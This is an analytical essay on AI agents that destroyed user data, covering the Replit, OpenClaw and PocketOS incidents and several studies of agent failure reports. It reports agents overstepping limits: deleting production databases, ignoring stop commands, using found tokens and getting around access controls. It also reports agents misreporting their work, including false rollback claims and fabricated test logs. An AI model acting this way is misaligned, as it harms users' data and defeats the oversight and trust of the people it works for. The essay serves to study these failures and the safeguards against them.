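In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app on Replit. Replit's agent writes an app from the user's descriptions and manages its database. The agent had access to the live data without Lemkin having to grant it, because Replit did not yet keep a separate database for development.

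Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) says the agent reportedly deleted a live production database during the freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. According to the newsletter aiengsimplified, the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and no software enforced it.

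The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the database. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. A user who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding records they could have restored with a few clicks.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically giving apps separate development and production databases. This uses software to protect production data, which Lemkin had tried to protect by instructing the agent. Replit also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent but it could not change anything. Lemkin kept using Replit, but complained soon afterwards that the agent had broken another freeze.

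### A safety researcher's inbox

Summer Yue of Meta was the safety researcher mentioned earlier whose open-source agent, OpenClaw, began deleting an inbox. In February 2026, Yue wrote on X about asking the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for confirmation before acting. Yue had knowingly connected the mailbox, and that instruction was the only safeguard against unwanted deletions.

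The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue admitted becoming overconfident as a result. The real inbox held far more mail. According to Yue, OpenClaw lost the instruction when it condensed the long session. If so, the test could not have revealed the problem, because that inbox was too small to cause it.

Yue saw the deletions as they happened and told the agent from a phone to stop. It continued, and Yue had to run to the computer to end it. In a reply that Yue posted, the agent admitted that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without approval, and said it had since saved the rule to its memory file. People can usually recover archived or trashed mail, so the permanent loss may have been small. But the saved rule is just another instruction, and the agent could ignore it as it did the first. This account of the incident comes from Yue's posts.

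### The token at PocketOS

The PocketOS case has better evidence, because both PocketOS and the company that hosted its data published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane gives the founder's account. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job.

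Jer Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. The token also allowed its holder to delete production volumes. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew this, and that they would never have stored the token if they had.

Railway, the hosting company, confirms much of the story. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane's word is the only evidence of what he knew about the token, but his account is more believable because Railway concedes that its token page didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

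The two accounts differ on whether Crane had a safer option. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or project, and users can restrict the project tokens to one environment, so Crane seems to have been wrong about environments and resources. He may have been right about operations, because Abdelwahab describes where these tokens work but not what they allow, and mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that connect through OAuth. A token limited to PocketOS's production project might still have been able to delete the database, while one that could only manage web addresses could not have deleted it.

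### What Crane thought would stop the agent

Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." He was relying on the agent working in staging, the safety rules PocketOS had written for it, the guardrails Cursor advertised against destructive actions, and Railway's backups.

The written rules prohibited guessing and, according to the agent's own later account, destructive Git commands that the user hadn't asked for. Read literally, the Git rule covers actions such as overwriting a project's shared history, but not a request to Railway. The intention was clear enough, but the wording of the rules might not have prohibited this deletion.

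The other protections failed too. Once the agent had a token for the whole account, it was no longer confined to the staging environment. Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Railway also stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they appeared to have been deleted too. Crane says the deletion took a single call and nine seconds, so he had no chance to interrupt it.

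When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Many reports treated this as a confession. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* warns that an agent can write a fluent explanation afterwards that has no causal connection to what happened, so the session log is better evidence. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents and has a commercial interest in its advice, but Crane showed its interviewer the log, the rules file and the token.

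### Which key, and whose agent

Press accounts of the PocketOS incident differ on basic facts. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent used a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and then searched for the backups. Crane and Railway both say the agent used a Railway token, and Crane says a single call deleted the database and its backups.

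Cursor's developer is Anysphere, according to its listing in Slack's app directory, and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* also gives Anysphere as the legal entity. Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway hosted the data. Mallett (2026) mistakenly says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib (2026) mistakenly calls it Railway's code editor in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. SpaceX didn't own Cursor at the time of the deletion, because it only completed its purchase in August 2026.

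TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* also differs subtly from Crane's account of how the agent got its access. It describes Cursor as "allowed to operate with production-level access". The token did allow this, but the phrase suggests that someone decided to give the agent that access, and by Crane's account nobody did. If Crane chose to give a coding agent access to the production system, he took a known risk. But if he didn't know what the token could do, he needed to look for old keys in his files, and thinking more carefully about the agent would not have helped him much.

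### How the data came back

Crane noticed the loss quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS reverted to a three-month-old backup.

By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving at rental offices to collect cars that the software no longer showed as booked. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment service was still billing them.

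PocketOS got its data back on Sunday, after waiting about two days. According to Leib, Crane said Cooper had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also said 30 minutes, but counted from when the two of them connected.

Railway had separate off-site copies, which it keeps for disasters such as a data centre fire whether or not a customer sets up backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Crane had no way of seeing that, and he published his account believing that three months of records were gone.

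The first account of the PocketOS incident was still being repeated in October, when Prada (2026) recalled in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* that an agent had "basically" wiped out someone's entire company by deleting the code that made it run. The agent had deleted data rather than code, and PocketOS had all of it back within days.

### What the companies changed

Before the incident, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway had known about this difference. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained it to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. The employee said the documentation described API deletions as permanent.

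After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay and no longer deleted the backups immediately. It also promised to make clearer what each token can access. Cooper told ABC News that the improvements were already in development, so the publicity may have affected their timing more than their content. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one Railway user reports adding an extra backup after reading Crane's post, and another asks for keys with narrower permissions.

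Crane had also asked for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. That step works only if the person judges the request correctly, and more than a third of Yan's participants approved the permanent deletion of a timesheet. A delay works if somebody notices the loss in time. Crane noticed within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have saved his database, but it would not help Ana if she didn't open her recordings folder for six months.

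Railway's blog post also promoted a feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators disable certain actions for other members of a workspace. The two policies available at the time limited the creation of public web addresses and public network connections, so neither would have stopped the agent from deleting a volume.

Railway wants agents to use its newer connection, which issues short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. This would remove the problem of an old key left in a file. But an agent can still misuse any tool that changes something, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection in writing that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

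Tom's Hardware had not seen a statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Other toolmakers have also made it harder for agents to destroy data. Prisma makes software that developers use to manage databases. When a database no longer matched its design, the software used to offer to reset it, warning that all data would be lost, and a user could agree by typing one letter. Prisma has since removed that offer, and its software now refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a human explicitly consents. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the company's blog, Madden (2026) argues that such losses are failures of tools, not of agents. Prisma has a new version to promote, but the old prompt is a good example of his point, because it relied on a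 developer stopping to think before typing the letter, and an agent could type it without doing so.

Crane kept using agents. A few days after the deletion, he told ABC News that he would still use AI every day for everything his company did, and that it would be stupid not to. He also said that people didn't fully understand the risks. According to ServiceNow's article, he showed its interviewer what he had changed in his systems, but the article doesn't describe the changes. The public record therefore doesn't show how much less access he now gives agents.

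### Two stories from autumn 2026

The evidence is weaker for the two deletions that attracted the most attention in autumn 2026. In September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that a developer had accused Claude Code of deleting 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Its source was a Reddit post that the developer had since deleted. Claude Code can delete files that quickly, but without the post it is hard to check what permissions the developer had given it, or whether the files were permanently lost.

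If the numbers are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second. A user who stopped it after five seconds would have lost more than 2,300 files. Anthropic's usage data suggests that experienced users rely more on interrupting the agent, but interrupting can limit the loss only if the deletion is slow enough, as it was in Yue's inbox.

On 14 October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, but the story was discredited within days. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, who claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. The season was five weeks from its premiere, and the broadcaster, TV4, postponed it to 2027.

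An AI agent was reported to have deleted an entire season of a Swedish reality TV series, but *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) described the claim as disputed the same day. TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the season by mistake and that no AI was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's programme director also blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again.

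TV4 was investigating its own show, and no outsider has published a separate finding. But a named executive reporting the result of an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources, so this case should not count as an agent failure. Some people will still remember it as one. Prada's article opens by attributing the deletion to an agent, directly below a subheading in which TV4 blames human error.

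### Whether anyone chose the access

Only three of these cases have enough detail for a comparison.

| Case | How the agent got its access | What the person relied on | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Came with the product, which used one database for development and live data | An instruction to change nothing | Kept using Replit, which separated the databases |
| Yue's inbox | Chosen by the user | An instruction to confirm first | The agent saved the rule as another instruction |
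| PocketOS | Unknown to the user, through a token made for another purpose | Written rules, a staging environment and backups | Kept using agents, under limits not made public |

Of the three, only Yue clearly decided to give an agent the access it misused, and that decision came with a condition that no software enforced. Lemkin knew that the agent worked on the database but he lacked a way to suspend its access for a few days, while Crane didn't know that the access existed.

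Because of these differences, a better permission prompt would have helped more in some cases than in others. It would have helped Lemkin, and it would have helped Yue if the software showed it regardless of what the agent remembered. Crane's agent acted through a general command to contact a web service, so a prompt might have shown him a long line of code containing `volumeDelete` and an identifier that didn't reveal whether the volume was staging or production. Some developers would have noticed the danger, but others would have approved the command.

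All three people had stated a limit in words, but each agent's technical permissions allowed it to exceed that limit. Agent failures may be more varied than these cases suggest, because people whose sandboxes work have no loss to report.

### Deletion as a repair

Ana's agent deleted more than she asked it to. Crane's agent deleted data while trying to get past an error, though he hadn't asked it to delete anything. In a similar case at DataTalks.Club in March 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted the entire production database while cleaning up duplicates it had created by mistake, according to aiengsimplified.

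Railway's own built-in agent may have done the same. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reports asking it to analyse a connection error. The agent allegedly deleted the database, set up a new one and replaced the disk, which held about 400 megabytes of backups, with an empty one. This account comes from one customer's undated post and conflicts with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway's agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review.

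An agent may treat deleting a broken component and creating a new one as a reasonable way to clear an error, and on a test system it often is. But databases hold data that nobody can recreate. Users are unlikely to expect a deletion when they ask an agent to investigate an error, because the request doesn't sound dangerous. Most of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they examine requests to write or delete more closely, but Crane never received a request that he could have examined.

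People therefore can't decide how much access an agent needs just by asking whether the task involves deletion. A developer who would supervise an agent told to "clean up the old database" might let it work alone, with the same permissions, when told to "find out why the login fails."

### Why famous cases can't show how common losses are

Nobody in Railway's forum replied to the customer who reported losing 400 megabytes. Crane's post was viewed 6.8 million times within five days. He ended it by inviting reporters to contact him, and he had a dramatic story, a written "confession" to quote and customers stranded on a Saturday morning. Many people who lose files to an agent have none of these, and a company may not want its customers to hear of such a loss.

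The number of stories depends on how many sessions people run, how often a session ends in a serious loss, and how often a loss becomes public:

stories = sessions × loss rate × share of losses that become public

Liu and colleagues reported 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions in a week, or about 700 million a year at that rate. If one session in a million ended in a serious loss and one loss in a hundred became a news story, there would be about 700 losses and seven stories a year. If one session in 10,000 ended in a loss but only one loss in 10,000 reached the news, there would be about 70,000 losses and still seven stories. The number of stories alone can't show which case is true, although agents cause a hundred times as many losses in the second.

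Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and merged duplicate reports, but they warn that their catalogue can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found. It also doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they decline to estimate a failure rate from it.

Publicity may also affect whether users recover their data. Crane got his data back after he posted to a large audience and reached Railway's chief executive. A support employee told the customer who lost a volume on 13 April that the deletion was permanent. Railway could evidently recover at least one volume after an API deletion, so the answer may have depended on who asked and how much public attention they drew. If so, the famous cases would make recovery look easier than it is for an ordinary user, while also making the original losses look more dramatic.

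## What collections of incident reports show

Lemkin, Yue and Crane had each stated a limit that no software enforced. Larger collections of failures show that people also rely on limits that look much firmer but still don't hold. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public issue reports on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. In 12 episodes, the person relied on the product to behave as its documentation or interface indicated. In five, they relied on a control they had configured, and in another five, on an instruction they had written.

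Three other collections cover more failures in less detail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents misusing their access to files. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issue reports on coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. Kumar and colleagues maintain a registry of 487 records, but many describe attacks or demonstrations by security researchers.

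| Collection | What it contains | Who classified the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | 30 episodes, each reconstructed step by step | One researcher |
| *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* | 290 reports of file misuse, 83 of which describe weaknesses without demonstrated harm | An AI agent, whose labels the researchers reviewed |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 failures during ordinary use | Three annotators |
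| Kumar and colleagues | 487 events of many kinds | One curator, then a second reviewer |

The first three collections draw heavily on the same public issue trackers, so one loss may appear in several of them and their counts can't be added together.

### The limit a person relies on

Yan uses the term "perceived control contract" for the limit a person relies on when they let an agent continue without asking again. People base it on signals that vary widely in strength, such as an enforced sandbox, a written instruction and the agent's past habits. Suppose Ana has a rule against `rm` and a note about her recordings in CLAUDE.md, and she has seen the agent move files to the trash for a month. She may feel safe without knowing which of the three is protecting her.

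Yan compared what each person relied on with what the software enforced, and found four kinds of gap.

| Gap | What it means | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement | The control worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it | 17 |
| Unseen capability | The person didn't know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 |
| Instruction treated as enforced | The person relied on written words that a model might not follow | 5 |
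| Broken control | The person understood the control correctly, but it did not hold | 3 |

In one case of unclear enforcement, a Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project subfolder, which is a documented feature. The program loaded those rules only when the agent opened a file with one specific tool, but the agent's instructions in auto mode were to prefer shell commands. The agent therefore edited files without the rules and left an invisible stray character in one. By the time the user noticed, days later, the backups contained the damaged file, so restoring from them brought the damage back.

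One user's email address ended up in ten saved versions of their code because the program had given the model the address they signed in with. The user didn't know the program did this.

In the most destructive case of a user relying on an instruction as if the system enforced it, Gemini CLI deleted thousands of current notes that had no backup. The user had asked it to leave recent files alone and delete only old, unused ones after showing them first. The user's message had no punctuation and was easy to misread, so Yan classifies the case as both an ambiguous instruction and a missing confirmation step. For all five episodes in this group, the only evidence is the account of the person who reported it.

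The evidence is better for one of the broken controls. Another Gemini CLI user wrote rules to block dangerous commands, including those that delete branches, and checked the program's list, which showed 14 active rules. The agent still deleted a branch twice, and a contributor to the project reproduced the problem. The user recovered the branch from a remote copy.

Making existing controls more reliable would have helped in three of these episodes. In the other 17 where a control existed, the person needed to see what it covered. These counts depend on a judgement about what each product was supposed to do. Someone whose documented safety rules never loaded could reasonably call that a broken control, even if the program's rule loader worked as its developers intended.

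Some products do disclose such gaps. Google's *Policy engine*, a page of the Gemini CLI documentation, warns that rules in a project's own policy folder currently have no effect, and tells users to set them at the user or administrator level. A developer who misses the warning could write a careful rule that gives no protection. In another of Yan's episodes, a "demo mode" for screen sharing turned off a user's project permissions for three days while the product's own diagnostic reported no problem.

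Hidden controls can also be too strict. Codex's desktop app refused deletions that users had clearly authorised, although the visible settings gave it full access. Those settings also turned off approval requests, so the users had no way to approve the deletions. One user examined the app's internals and found that a saved mode was overriding the visible settings.

People sometimes remove limits that get in their way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a Cursor user who turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

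### When people notice

Nobody in Yan's 30 episodes reported noticing a problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 noticed only after damage had occurred.

The zero is largely a result of how Yan chose the episodes. Yan included a report only if it described an agent's action, or a change in its controls, that had real consequences, so a user who read a prompt, saw the danger and clicked "No" would have had nothing to report that qualified. The experiments described earlier are better evidence of whether people refuse dangerous actions when prompted. In one of them, people refused about six in ten cases of overreach when asked to approve each action. The 16 late discoveries are more informative than the zero, because an episode could qualify whether the person noticed the problem early or late.

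*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that, in reports showing when the user became aware of the harm, 83% noticed immediately and 10% noticed later. The remaining 8% were still unaware, but those reports came from security researchers and mostly concerned stolen credentials. These figures are compatible with Yan's count, because even the users who noticed immediately did so after the harm had occurred. A user who immediately notices a missing folder can restore it if they have a backup.

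Some losses aren't visible on the screen. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. Claude Code chose a database that cost $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30.

Agents' own reports are an unreliable way to check what they did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where their reaction is known. Al Hasan and Biswas found unsupported claims of having done or investigated something in 86 of the 547 failures they examined, and fabricated evidence, such as fake test logs, in 53. In one case, a developer told an agent to add code without changing any existing code. According to the developer, the agent changed a configuration file, then falsely said it had reversed the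 change.

### Whether stopping works

People's attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in six of Yan's episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed in another eight. Five people made no attempt, and the result is unknown in the other three episodes. About one in four of the 22 attempts with a known result succeeded completely.

A stop can leave the cause of the problem in place or set off another harmful action. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" after the agent began making edits they hadn't requested. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to undo its changes without checking for unsaved work, which that command can destroy. In a Codex episode, the program displayed an error although the change had gone through. The error prompted a second attempt, which created duplicate work.

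Incident reports probably underrepresent successful interventions, since a developer who stops an agent in time has less reason to file one. Session logs have less of this bias because they include ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from Baumann and colleagues' collection. It looked for "misalignment", defined as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did.

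They found 16,118 such episodes, only 9.3% of which showed a resolution within the conversation. In 91.5% of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. The definition of an episode favours this result, because a mistake the agent fixes before anyone complains may not count. Still, telling the agent about a problem the developer had noticed was a common way to get it fixed.

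### What people lost

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* measures harm in 207 of its 290 reports. Deletions made up 39%, unwanted writes such as overwriting a file 44%, and leaked secrets the rest. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of reports. Among cases with a known recovery outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, including 23% in which the user lost everything affected. Another 29% took substantial effort to fix, and 31% were easy to fix.

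Of the 207 reports counted in these percentages, 49 are demonstrations of how an attacker could exploit an agent, not accidents. Among accidents alone, the share of leaks is probably lower and the share of deletions higher.

The accidents varied widely. One agent was asked to delete only the files it had created and deleted all of the project's code. Another tried to delete a file named `~`, but that character also stands for the user's home directory, so it deleted the home directory instead. A sandbox that limited changes to the project folder could have prevented the second loss but not the first.

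Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures they studied as high or critical in severity. Data loss occurred in 170, a security breach in 101 and financial loss in 48. More than 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. A similar request led Crane's agent to delete a volume.

Agents also got around access controls or other permission limits in 100 reported failures. In a separate example, a developer asked an agent to investigate an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, took secrets from a local file and used them in a request. The secrets ended up in an outside service's logs. The developer presumably wanted the error explained and would have been surprised to learn that the investigation had put the secrets at risk.

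Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure rises directly with an agent's autonomy. Their data can't establish that, as their discussion of limitations makes fairly clear, because they don't know how often people use agents for each task. Bug fixing may produce many failures because developers do a lot of it. Their comparison of severity is more useful because it doesn't depend on how common each task is. Of the reported failures in bug fixing, 65.1% were of high or critical severity, while more than half of those in documentation were less severe. However, people are probably more likely to report severe failures.

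Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures that had no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. A generative AI system took the action in only 38 of the 92, and 34 of those 38 caused real harm. Most of the other 54 involved physical autonomous machines.

The registry contains even less information about access. The field for what tools the agent could use is "unknown" in all 487 records, and 390 records don't show whether a safeguard held or failed. Only one of the 38 failures involved an agent that needed approval for important actions. This might be because approval prevents harm, because few agents in the sources needed approval, or because nobody publicises actions that users refused.

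### From instructions to controls people can inspect

Yan rated the effort of recovery as at least moderate in 18 of the 19 episodes that described it in enough detail. Some people also had to figure out which version of their work was the real one. After two restarts, a Codex user found that the latest conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint had a "Continue" button. They didn't press it because the agent might have repeated steps that had already taken effect.

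After an incident, people tended to rely less on the agent to follow a rule and more on a mechanism they could inspect. One person added a check that runs before any helper agent writes to a file. Others turned off, or planned to turn off, a feature whose effects they couldn't predict. Another moved their safety rules to a place where the agent would always load them, though the rules were still only instructions.

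Most of the reports end with the workaround, so they don't show whether the new habits lasted. The writers were also mostly experienced developers, who could build their own checks. Ana probably couldn't, and would need the product to provide them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. Reviewing a list of changed files should be easier than predicting what a command will do, although a tired user could still approve the list without reading it.

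### Agreeing to less than the agent can do

Trust, declining attention and the effort of reading prompts can each explain why someone gives an agent more access, but these explanations are incomplete if the person misunderstands what they are giving. Ana's request to clean up old files set one boundary, her belief about what the agent could do set a second, and its technical abilities set a third, which is the only one a permission setting records.

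Broad permission is therefore weaker evidence of trust than it appears. A developer who lets an agent run freely because they believe a rule blocks every deletion hasn't shown that they would accept the risk of a deletion. They may have judged the agent accurately but misjudged the rule, and learning more about how often the agent makes mistakes would do little to correct their view of the rule.

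An approval prompt may not tell users enough about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which uninformative prompts contributed to the incident. A prompt might ask whether to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A user who approves it has agreed to run the command, but arguably not to everything the script does.

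Other people knew they were taking a risk. Auto-approve was a factor in 80 of the same 290 reports, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* says these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Yan's collection would tend to miss such people because a report had to contain an identifiable expectation about control, and someone who knowingly removed every limit and then lost their files might have had no such expectation.

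At most 22 of Yan's 30 episodes involve an agent that did more than the person had agreed to, because three were about blocked actions and five were about failures to display or restore saved work. The collections show convincingly that people can consent to less than an agent is able to do, but not whether more losses come from misunderstandings or from risks that people knowingly take.

### Why the counts are not rates

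How severe failures appear depends strongly on the source of the data. In the session logs, Tang and colleagues found that in 90.5% of episodes the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Another 1,361 episodes caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, an agent exceeded an explicit limit on its authority, for example by publishing a release without confirmation. In Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, by contrast, almost 60% of failures were of high or critical severity. Both findings can be true, since few people publicly report small annoyances.

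Eleven cases of hard-to-reverse damage in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 1,000 to one in 3,700. The uncertainty is larger still because a model classified the severity, and it matched the human experts on only 64% of a test sample. A handful of errors among 16,118 episodes could halve or double the count. The logs also don't capture losses when developers closed the program without complaining to it. But if the rate were roughly right for the 13.5 million Copilot sessions counted in one week, there would be about 7,000 such cases a week, nearly all of them unknown to the public.

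Without similar figures for ordinary use, the 80 reports involving auto-approve can't show how dangerous that setting is. Let *s* be the share of all sessions that use it. If users are equally likely to report a failure with or without auto-approve, and the other 210 reports came from sessions without it, then

relative rate of failure = (80 / 210) ÷ (*s* / (1 − *s*))

If *s* is 25%, Anthropic's August figure for the share of Claude Code sessions that start in a mode without prompts, reported failures are about 1.1 times as frequent with auto-approve as without it. If *s* is 10%, they are 3.4 times as frequent. The reports cover many products over two years, so the right value of *s* is unknown.

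Researchers can also lose relevant cases when they clean their data. For *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,864 bugs in the same three products that Yan studied. They removed reports that they attributed to user misuse or configuration errors, which is sensible in a study of software defects. But a user's misunderstanding of what a rule covers can look like a configuration error, so that filter might have removed much of Yan's largest group.

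Yan's counts have weaknesses too. One person did all the coding, with an AI assistant proposing candidate codes. That person never did the planned second pass over a fifth of the episodes. There is no record of why the first 16 reports were chosen for close reading. The last batch of 30 reports still produced five new families of technical problem, so reading more reports might have changed the proportions. The 17 cases of unclear enforcement are good evidence that the problem exists and takes many forms, but the true share could be well above or below 17 in 30.

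Having more people label the reports solves only some of the problems with these collections. Al Hasan and Biswas's two additional annotators were trained on the first author's categories, then agreed almost perfectly with that author on small test sets. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the second reviewer could see the first person's labels, so the review doesn't measure independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents.

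These checks can't recover facts that the original report left out. Someone who misunderstood a control may not know which rules, mode or sandbox were active when the agent acted, and so can't report them. Products could attach that information automatically, after removing passwords and other secrets. Researchers could then compare the settings the user thought were active with those that actually were.

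## Trust and delegation after a failure

Incident reports usually end soon after the loss, so they rarely show whether the writer went on to trust agents less. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked users about this directly in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They first used 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents to list 23 kinds of failure, ranging from excessive flattery to bypassing security controls. In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users rated a selection of these failures.

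Each participant read a short scenario for each of five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced that kind. They also rated from 1 to 5 how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards. Of the 365 sets of ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure, 114 from people who had not but found it plausible, and 64 from people who thought it wouldn't happen in their work.

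| Compared with people who had experienced the failure | Seriousness | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found it plausible | 0.60 higher | 0.48 lower | 0.87 lower |
| Thought it wouldn't happen | 0.84 higher | 0.34 lower (could be chance) | 0.98 lower |

People who had experienced a failure therefore took it less seriously and were more willing to continue. This fits poorly with the simple prediction that a bad result makes people withdraw access.

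People were least willing to delegate after an agent bypassed a security control. Their willingness averaged 2.14, 0.90 points below the average for other kinds of failure, and they rated the seriousness of the failure at 4.24 on average. Only five of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it. People who hadn't experienced the failure they rated were less willing to delegate in general, which explains some of the 0.90-point gap, but probably only about 0.2 points.

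Participants rated the seriousness of an agent asking for permission unnecessarily near the other end of the scale, at 1.93. A single needless prompt evidently doesn't bother people much, even if hundreds wear them out.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

Mittal and colleagues compare their result to the description-experience gap, a finding from research on risky choices. People tend to give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn of it from experience. One common reason is that a small sample usually misses rare events, as Ana's 500 clean actions probably would, while someone who reads how often a disaster happens knows about it immediately.

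This can't be the whole explanation here, because the experienced participants had seen the failure themselves, though perhaps not in its worst form. In one scenario, an agent departs from an agreed plan and ends up wiping a live database. Participants who had seen an agent stray from a plan were asked to rate their own most recent case, which might have been trivial. Participants without that experience had to imagine the failure, possibly with the wiped database fresh in mind.

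The questions also differed. Participants who had experienced an incident reported how likely they had been to delegate again, while the others predicted how they would react. The gaps of 0.60 and 0.87 points therefore combine the effect of experience with the effects of incident severity and of remembering a reaction rather than predicting one.

Recovering from a failure could still give people good reason to feel reassured, because they now know how to do it and may expect to notice the next one sooner. Across the 23 kinds of failure, participants judged the hardest to notice to be the most serious.

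People also forget a lot of what goes wrong. Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a task that an agent had handled badly. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it said they had experienced it. A failure that people can't recall without help probably has little influence on what they delegate next.

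### The people who stopped

Another explanation is that the people who reacted most strongly to failures weren't in the study. Participants averaged 4.73 on a scale where 4 meant using agents about once a day and 5 meant many times a day. Someone who gave up on agents after losing a folder would have been unlikely to qualify.

It's possible to work out how many such people it would take to remove the gap. Suppose that those who experienced a failure and carried on rated their willingness at 4 on average, and that everyone who quit would have answered 1. If 29% had quit, the average for the whole group would be

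0.71 × 4 + 0.29 × 1 = 3.13

That is 0.87 points lower, so the entire difference in willingness would disappear. It is hard to believe that 29% of people abandon agents because of flattery, but that rate is much more plausible among people who lose a database.

The study's design rules out one version of this objection. Most people rated both familiar and unfamiliar failures, and the analysis allowed for some participants being more forgiving than others. But no adjustment can supply answers from people who had already stopped using agents. To include them, researchers would need to recruit former users as well, or follow a group of users from before their first failure.

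### What users change

Mittal and colleagues also asked participants what they did, or would do, after a failure. Among people who had experienced the failure, the most common longer-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions, at 36%. Others checked its work by hand or changed its permissions. People who only imagined the failure proposed permission changes more often.

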